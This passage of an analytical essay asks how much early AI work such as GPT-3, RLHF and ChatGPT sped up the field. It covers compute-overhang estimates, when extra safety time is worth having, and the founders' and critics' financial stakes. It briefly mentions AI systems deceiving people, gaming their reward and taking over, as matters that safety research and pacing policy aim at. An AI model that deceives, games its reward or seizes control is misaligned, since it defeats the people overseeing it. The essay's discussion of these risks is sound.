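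The team used three families of Meta's Llama models to separate the effect of computing power from that of algorithms. The models in each family differed in training compute but shared a recipe, so the team could measure what compute alone added. They credited the rest of the leading models' gains, about 0.3 units a year, to better algorithms. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

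That leaves about 0.25 units a year for computing power. If all work on AI models stopped for a year while factories kept making chips at the usual rate, developers would end the year 0.55 units behind, then recover 0.25 by using the stored chips. They would still be 0.3 units behind, or about six and a half months of ordinary progress. An overhang of chips alone would therefore cancel a little under half of the delay. This estimate is very uncertain because Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for algorithms, which means chips could cancel anywhere from about 10 to 80 percent of the delay.

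Jared Kaplan, who helped lead the original scaling-laws work, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. For example, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 points on Anthropic's capability index while their loss after initial training stayed almost the same, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The 2020 scaling laws predict only that loss. If algorithms account for, say, three quarters of progress, stored chips would cancel only three months of a one-year delay.

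However, algorithmic improvements can also accumulate. If researchers kept making them during a ban on large training runs, developers could catch up almost completely when the ban ended. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a training run that costs $10 billion would cost $1 billion about 15 months later. The two scenarios that Christiano compares are therefore not very different.

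So far, the early rush into AI has not produced his expensive world. Radar Digital also reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, not counting staff or experiments. The most capable models may have cost more. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models could be exceptions to "most", and guessed that one of them took 3 × 10^26 operations. Even so, a developer could scale up a long way before reaching $10 billion.

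Chips and ideas are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A stock of chips could make such ideas suddenly valuable. Researchers also need chips to test ideas, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

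speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ho and colleagues' figures imply that training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. If a year's delay left researchers with 4.5 times as many chips for experiments, software progress would be about twice as fast afterwards (4.5^0.45 ≈ 2). The accumulated chips could therefore cause a burst of progress even if nobody used them for one giant training run.

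### Would the chips have piled up?

Remmelt Ellen, the critic of Anthropic's founders, objected in 2025 that the argument assumes powerful AI is inevitable. Governments can ban a technology, especially before society depends on it, and stored chips do no harm if nobody may use them. One commenter replied that there was little evidence anyone could stop AI progress in today's economy. But a limit could be temporary and still prevent a jump if governments raised it a little each year, because developers would then use up the stored chips gradually.

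A more damaging objection is that AI's early success is one reason companies make so many chips. Ellen raised this with a defender of Anthropic who thought earlier language models meant a slower, safer final stage. The defender agreed that the boom had increased the supply of AI chips but didn't think this changed the conclusion.

The growth rate of the chip stock can change the conclusion a great deal. Suppose the stock of suitable chips grows 4.5-fold a year during an AI boom, but only 1.4-fold when people buy them mainly for games and other uses. After two years, the stock would be about 20 times its original size with the boom and about twice its original size without it. If developers then used all the chips, they would gain about 0.5 units with the boom and 0.1 without it, on the scale used by Ho and colleagues. The larger gain requires companies to keep buying AI chips for years while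 AI makes no progress.

The overhang argument assumes that companies would keep buying AI chips during a pause in training. That was unlikely in 2019, when AI had few paying customers, but it is more plausible now. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for the text AI models process appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips to process it. If training stopped now, companies would still buy chips to serve their customers and could later divert them to training. The overhang argument therefore works better as an objection to a pause today than as a defence of GPT-3.

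Ellen also pointed out that a reckless developer could use the same argument. Sam Altman made it in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, and later asked the United Arab Emirates to invest in making many more chips. This doesn't refute the argument, but someone who worries about a surplus of chips should not want to add to it. Christiano is consistent here, since he told Dwarkesh Patel that people who want to slow AI down should limit computing power.

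The early work also did not make later progress smooth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, with the change coming at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and progress in Anthropic's about a year later, each by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. If so, developers overlooked abilities that language models had through more than a year of intense competition after ChatGPT. Christiano could reply that the change would have been more sudden if people had ignored language models for longer, but nobody can check that.

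The overhang argument excuses the early work only if, without that work, chips or ideas would have accumulated almost as fast, developers would have been free to use them all at once, and the resulting rush would have done more harm than the extra time did good. The early work helped create the demand for AI chips, so the argument has to rest mainly on ideas and attention.

### When is extra time worth having?

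Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, because only then can they study realistic cases of an AI deceiving people or gaming its reward. This is partly why he thought that starting the rush into AI a week early would do no major harm, since people in 2018 were doing little each week to reduce the risk from AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks what anyone would have done with the time gained by a pause in 2023. He writes that models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria." He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight," so he thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now.

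Both men have also relied on the opposite view. Anthropic kept its first Claude for safety research in 2022, and Amodei has long argued that such research needs large models. If the models then were like bacteria, safety research was a weaker reason to build them. Christiano defends RLHF partly by arguing that doing it early let researchers start on the next problem sooner, which helps only if early time is useful. He could answer that RLHF was unusually good preparation, unlike most other work in 2018. But he left OpenAI in 2021 to work on theory, which depends more on years of thought than on powerful models.

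Laws and treaties also take years, and governments can start on them before dangerous models exist. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power away from capabilities research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and would use it to set up more lasting policies. If that is the best use of extra time, and if politicians would have acted without being alarmed by something like ChatGPT, the years before 2023 were worth more than Amodei's comparison suggests.

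### Did the early work use up the time Amodei wants now?

Amodei values the time between the first models worth studying and the first that are critically dangerous. If GPT-3 and everything after it came a year early, this period is as long as it would have been anyway. Researchers lost a year in which they had only weak models to study, and delaying GPT-3 in 2020 would not have given them an extra year with stronger models in 2026.

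But early work may also have shortened the later period. If that period would have lasted three years, and a race that began with ChatGPT makes progress 10 to 30 percent faster throughout, researchers lose about three to eight months of the time Amodei considers most valuable. They lose nothing if another company would have started an equally intense race before the period began.

A later start could also have shortened the useful period if developers had entered it with a surplus of chips. By Ho and colleagues' figures, one year's surplus would add about five and a half months of progress if the chip stock grows at the boom's pace, or about one month if it grows 1.4-fold. Starting a year early could therefore have lengthened the useful period by up to about five months or shortened it by up to seven. Which is more likely depends on whether the early work changed the number of chips more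 than it changed the intensity of the race, and neither Christiano nor Amodei has estimated that.

Early work also matters less to this period if AI now drives its own progress, because the period's length would then depend more on what companies do now than on when GPT-3 appeared. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that capabilities may improve faster as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

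The argument from useful time is therefore a better defense of GPT-3 than of Anthropic's recent work. Amodei doesn't say exactly when models became worth studying, but on his account it happened between 2023 and 2026. During those years Anthropic hurried to match OpenAI's reasoning models, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had since sped up. If that sped up the whole field, it used up some of the time Amodei now wants to gain.

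## How far do money and motive colour these judgments?

Christiano and Amodei have each treated early research time as valuable when defending their own work, and as much less valuable when explaining why they did not want AI to slow down sooner. Each man's inconsistency favours his own record, which he has reasons to want to look good, although people are often inconsistent by accident.

### What Anthropic's founders own

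Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million worth of shares in the offering and still holds about 240 million shares. On 20 November, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, valued each remaining holding at about $20 billion.

The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. People often count Benjamin Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper, as an eighth co-founder. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, notes that the company does not count him as one in its filing, and his stake is undisclosed.

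All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued this at $112 billion at the offering price. The pledge is not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. If they keep it, each will still have about $4 billion.

The pledge reduces a founder's selfish interest in the share price but doesn't remove it. If the price falls by a tenth, each founder loses about $2 billion on paper, with about $400 million coming from the part they mean to keep and $1.6 billion from the part they mean to give away. A founder who sincerely wants to do good with the money therefore also has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to prosper, and may be less suspicious of a bias that serves a good cause.

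The founders can also give away their shares without giving up control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and no right to profits. A firm owned by the seven founders holds it. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the firm votes the special share. That share disappears only when the number of founders in the firm has been below three for 90 days. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

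Admitting to having sped AI up is harder for someone who controls a leading AI company, because they then have to explain why the company is still racing. A retired scientist can admit it without having to change anything.

These stakes have grown in value very fast. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public. Anthropic shares could not have influenced what Amodei told Karen Hao in 2019, before the company existed, but they are a strong reason for caution about anything he wrote in 2026.

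### Stakes other than shares

Christiano's financial interest is far smaller, if he has one at all. After leaving OpenAI in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2023 he joined the trust that elects much of Anthropic's board, and in 2024 he left it to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested," and he has no known shares in the company. It is unclear whether he kept any financial interest in OpenAI.

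His reputation is more obviously at stake. He became known for RLHF, and he got his later posts partly because other people trusted his judgment of AI risk. If he concluded that RLHF did more harm than good, he would have to accept that he had misjudged that risk in one of the biggest decisions of his career.

Personal ties matter too, because the people in this dispute know each other unusually well. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Holden Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky has since married her and joined Anthropic. Her entry in the filing includes about 264,500 of his options and share units, worth at most about $23 million at the closing price on 23 November. When he argued in 2023 that a careful AI company speeds up its rivals only a little, he was also judging his wife's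 work and, indirectly, his own grant.

The critics also have stakes. Hao has a book to sell, and so do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have spent decades warning that AI companies would bring disaster. Habryka runs a forum that depends on donations. Remmelt Ellen campaigns against developing powerful AI, and a finding that Anthropic made little difference would weaken that campaign. Ben Goertzel, who attacked Coxon's motives, wants to build powerful AI himself.

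People who stayed out of the industry may also want to believe that they chose well. Below Ellen's essay, one reader recalled being on the edges of the same online circle while other members went on to build AI and often got rich. The reader felt relief rather than envy, at having been too "dull, lazy and distant" to take part in something ugly. A person who feels this way would be sorry to learn that the insiders had done no harm.

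The safety field as a whole is not impartial either. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation scheme, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Canelakes puts the total value of the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares at about $144 billion in late November, excluding the founders' pledge. Nobody has announced how much will go to AI safety, but one analysis for donors concluded that a large part of the money available for protecting the long-term future was already in Anthropic's shares. A researcher who hopes for a grant from that money has a reason to be polite about Anthropic. One newcomer to the field reported hearing such worries from several people, though this is hearsay.

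### What psychologists have found

In 1979 Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples who was responsible for 20 household activities, from making breakfast to causing arguments. Each spouse marked an answer on a line running from entirely the wife to entirely the husband. Accurate shares would have added up to 100 percent, but for 16 of the 20 activities the average total was higher. People claimed too much responsibility for bad things as well as good ones. Ross and Sicoly attributed this to memory, because people could give more examples of their own contributions than of their spouse's, and those with the most lopsided memories tended to claim the most responsibility.

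Research teams behave similarly. Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley found in 2016 that the excess grows with the number of authors on a paper, since each author has more colleagues whose work they can overlook.

In 2004, Amy Mezulis and colleagues studied a different bias, the tendency to explain good events by something lasting about oneself and bad events by circumstances. They combined 266 studies and found a large average difference of 0.96 standard deviations. If you compared a random explanation of a good event with a random explanation of a bad one, people would give themselves the bigger part in the good event about three times out of four. The difference was 1.05 in American samples but only 0.30 in Asian ones.

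When a project succeeds, both biases push people toward claiming too much credit. Both may have influenced Amodei's statement on his website that he led the development of GPT-2, which was more of a joint effort than GPT-3.

These two effects make opposite predictions when the outcome is a harm. Christiano remembers his own prototypes and meetings far better than those of a stranger at Google, so Ross and Sicoly's result predicts that he will blame himself too much. Mezulis's result predicts that he will blame circumstances, for instance by stressing that somebody else was certain to develop RLHF. His guess that he brought powerful AI a few days closer could be too high for the first reason or too low for the second, and psychology gives no reason to adjust it up rather than down.

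The experiments that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed in 1997 are closer to an argument between two camps. Pairs of people read the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to settle. Before bargaining, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a good guess. The motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the drivers', though both had read the same file.

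When people knew their role before reading the file, 28 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they learned it afterwards. The bias seems to arise as people take in the evidence, and most participants in the dispute over AI had chosen a side or an employer long before much of the evidence existed.

Telling people about the bias did not help. They came to expect it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case did help, cutting failures from 35 percent to 4. By this standard, Christiano gets little protection from his remark that people underestimate the risks of their own work, but he may get more from the pages he has spent setting out objections to RLHF.

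In the lawsuit experiment, the two sides' guesses differed by about 15 percent of the sum in dispute. A bias of that size could not explain why Habryka's highest figure for ChatGPT is 16 times Christiano's lowest. But bias may be larger among the people arguing about AI, who have little evidence to go on and, in some cases, billions of dollars at stake. The players in the experiment had a thick case file and very little money at stake.

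### Credit for one audience, inevitability for another

Telling investors that the scaling work was a great achievement, but telling critics that anyone would have done it, would be a sign of bias. Amodei comes close to this. According to his biography, he played a leading part in GPT-2 and GPT-3. But in an April 2025 essay on interpretability, he called AI progress "inexorable" and wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

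The two statements can both be true, since someone can be the first to do what others would soon have done. But readers will conclude from the biography that Amodei greatly affected the speed of AI, and from the essay that nobody could have. He could reconcile the two by estimating how much sooner GPT-3 came because of him, but he has not done so. By September 2026 he was proposing ways to slow AI development.

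A second comparison is with Anthropic's filing, whose readers were deciding whether to buy shares. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first reason Amodei gave for wanting a slower pace was the growing use of AI to build better AI. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic presented the same process six weeks later as the core of its business plan and told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He writes that it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

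Anthropic did warn investors in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," a phrase that few other companies have had to put in a prospectus. Lawyers also give every prospectus a dry tone. And Amodei has asked for a slowdown that applies to all the leading companies, so he can tell investors, without contradicting himself, that Anthropic must keep up until there is one. The two messages differ in emphasis, but each audience gets the emphasis it would prefer, as investors did in 2023 when the company boasted to them that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch.

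Christiano does better on this test. He first called RLHF's commercial effect unimportant in a post on LessWrong, where many readers think RLHF did harm. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose audience is broader and friendlier to technology, he was more willing to say that alignment work makes AI more usable and so adds to its other harms. If he had been trying to please each audience, he would probably have done the opposite.

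### Do people without shares give larger estimates?

The most natural test would be to compare estimates from people with and without shares in Anthropic, but there is too little data. None of Anthropic's seven founders is known to have published an estimate of how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the company or GPT-3. Karnofsky, who has a small holding in Anthropic himself and a very large one by marriage, has offered only the words "slight" and "moderate." All the estimates in days, weeks or years come from people with no known shares in the company.

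Those people disagree enormously. Christiano's guess of a few days and Ellen's of a few years both come from this group, though they answered different questions. Christiano and Habryka did answer the same question about the release of ChatGPT, and neither had a known financial reason to go high or low. Money therefore can't explain most of the disagreement on record. Christiano's guesses are the lowest, and he alone among them was estimating the effect of his own work, which fits a bias from concern for reputation better than one from money.

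Not all shareholders defend the early work. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, judged it more harshly than Christiano did, calling the release of GPT-2 the race's "starting gun."

Even if shareholders did give lower figures, that wouldn't show that owning shares had changed their opinions. People who think a company is dangerously speeding up AI are less likely to join it or invest in it, so the shareholders might simply have been less worried to begin with. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what people believed before they bought their shares.

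### Before and after ChatGPT

Statements from before November 2022 are useful because nobody yet had a famous product to defend or apologise for. Christiano's are fairly consistent with his later ones. His account of RLHF as a first step matches what he wrote in 2016, and he played down the acceleration in 2021 much as he did in January 2023. When he did change his mind, his new view was less favourable to himself. His claim that others were certain to develop RLHF is harder to check, because the evidence that RLHF researchers used to say otherwise is Habryka's memory.

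Anthropic's founders have given one motive for their scaling work more weight over time. In 2019 they already wanted models that could learn human values from feedback. They described this as "another underlying motivation" for the work in March 2023, and as "the whole reason" in *Building Anthropic*, while the work became more controversial. Different people may have been speaking, and people talk more loosely than they write. The change is also what one would expect if people remember their better reasons best.

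Anthropic's view of acceleration has also shifted, from avoiding excitement in 2022, to not wanting to advance capabilities in 2023, to accepting some acceleration in exchange for influence in 2026. Each change made it easier for the company to do what was good for its business. Amodei could answer that the world had changed, since holding back may prevent a race that hasn't started, but a company that holds back once the race is under way mostly loses. That is a serious answer, but it would be stronger if any of the changes had gone against the company's interests.

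### Concessions that cost something

People deserve more belief when they admit something damaging than when they deny it, and Christiano has made several such admissions. He has said that in some sense he caused a big acceleration, that the attention ChatGPT brought was probably bad on balance, and that safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF. The last is the most damaging because it calls into question whether he needed to do the work at all, and he made it voluntarily in a public reply to critics. His remark about ChatGPT appeared in October 2023, soon after he joined Anthropic's trust, so his new connection with a company that sells a chatbot had not made him view chatbots more favourably.

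It is harder to tell whether Amodei's admission that being ahead "also accelerates the field" went against his financial interest. He published it at the end of November 2026, after the shares had gone on sale, so it can't have put off buyers at the offering. It is also partly a boast, since only a leading company can accelerate the field, and shareholders may be pleased to hear that Anthropic is one. The same problem affects every claim of influence in this dispute, because an admission of speeding AI up that sounds like a confession to safety researchers can also attract investors.

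His call for a slowdown in September carried more risk, since he made it while preparing to sell shares in a company that depends on fast progress. Any damage it did is hard to find. Investors paid $83 a share, above the banks' marketed range of $70 to $78.

Critics have also made concessions that count against themselves or their arguments, though nobody on either side has fully adopted the other's view. Ellen wrote that the safety community had been wrong to support Anthropic's founders, and that Ellen had personally supported a wave of interpretability projects, which Ellen now thinks helped make scaling look safe. Ellen also granted that Anthropic's early releases were not major advances, which weakens the essay's case. Habryka admitted that his memory might be wrong.

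### Tallinn invested and Dai refused

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, has long paid for research on the dangers of AI. In the discussion below Ellen's essay, he described his policy as roughly to "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety." People often asked him why he would invest in something that worried him. He doubted that Anthropic had needed his money. He also argued that his giving depends on his wealth, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly.

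This is a hedge, because AI shares pay most when money for safety does the most good. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and a dollar for safety does twice as much good if progress is fast. A dollar in an ordinary fund becomes $3 either way. A dollar in AI shares becomes $5 if progress is fast and $1 if it is slow, which also averages $3. The fund then does 0.5 × 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 4.5 units of good, and the AI shares do 0.5 × 5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 5.5. Tallinn would do about a fifth more good for the same average return.

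The advantage shrinks if other donors do the same. When many people who care about AI safety own AI shares, they all become rich in the same circumstances, and each extra dollar then does less good because the best projects already have money. If this halves the value of a dollar in the fast case, the two investments in the example are equal, at 3 units each. The donors' analysis that found so much charitable money in Anthropic made this argument for owning less of the company.

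Another weakness, which Tallinn named himself, was that he couldn't easily sell shares in a private company, so the money would arrive too late if powerful AI came very soon. Anthropic's flotation has eased this problem, though most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell.

Tallinn also accepted as fair a criticism based on functional decision theory. Some philosophers hold this theory, under which a person should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had in practice followed policies like his. Each investor might truthfully say that their own money made no difference, just as each of Sempere's ten people could truthfully say that the other nine would have released GPT-2. But the investors might still have made a difference as a group. Tallinn's point about money is still partly right, because ordinary venture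 capitalists could have replaced all of them. If the whole group had refused to invest, Anthropic would then have lost some goodwill and some recruits, more than cash.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also wanted to avoid "becoming biased in favor of Anthropic in my thoughts and speech." Tallinn took the refusal for an application of functional decision theory, but Dai corrected him. Dai doubted that his choice was tied to anyone else's, and suspected that only something like copies of himself would make decisions that truly mirrored his own.

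Dai thus gave up money to stay impartial, and it has turned out to be a lot of money. Tallinn kept the shares and accepted the suspicion that comes with them, in return for money he could spend on safety. Neither choice removes bias entirely, since someone who has turned down a fortune on principle may be reluctant to find out that he didn't need to. But Dai would lose no money by changing his mind about Anthropic.

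Tallinn described a bias in the investing world that has little to do with any particular investment. Outside AI, he could not remember anyone worrying that a start-up might do more harm than good. He thought investors and technologists had become so used to not having this worry that they couldn't see AI as an exception. At an event in San Francisco, he had heard chief executives say they wanted to create lots of "externalities," meaning effects on other people, as if those could only be good.

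The Anthropic employee who had listed what would make them resign also took a less demanding precaution than Dai's: they made it a rule not to count their pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. A rule written in advance can't stop a person from interpreting events generously, as the argument over Anthropic's changed safety policy showed, but colleagues can at least refer back to it.

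### How much to discount

A person's motives affect how much weight their judgment deserves. Suppose we think it equally likely that some piece of research sped AI up a little or a lot. If a neutral expert who is right four times out of five tells us that the effect was small, the chance that it was small rises from 50 to 80 percent.

Now suppose the speaker did the research and hates to admit harm. She says "small" 98 percent of the time when the effect was small, and 80 percent of the time when it was large. If she says "small," the chance that she is right is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80), or about 55 percent. Her denial is very weak evidence that the effect was small, but it is never evidence that the effect was large. If she says "large," the chance that she is right is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91 percent, which is higher than we could get from the neutral expert's answer.

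The calculation applies to statements we have to take on trust, such as Christiano's estimate of a few days, which he himself calls a guess, and the founders' recollections of why they scaled up GPT-3. It doesn't apply to arguments, because anyone can check their steps. Karnofsky pointed out that launching a chatbot three months early can't by itself bring powerful AI forward by more than three months. He is married to Anthropic's president, but his argument would be just as sound if it came from Ellen, who campaigns against AI companies. Ellen's own point, that the boom in AI is one reason there are so many chips to worry about, is equally sound.

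Motives can still bias a debate when every argument in it is valid, because people choose which arguments to look for. Karnofsky had a reason to look for upper limits on the harm, and Ellen had a reason to look for causes that others had missed. A reader who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong with either account, but could still miss the considerations on the other side. Readers can correct for this by reading both and noticing which questions well-informed people don't address. Anthropic's founders, for example, know when their models were ready, what they held back and how quickly rivals answered each release, so they could estimate their company's effect on the race better than almost anyone who has tried.
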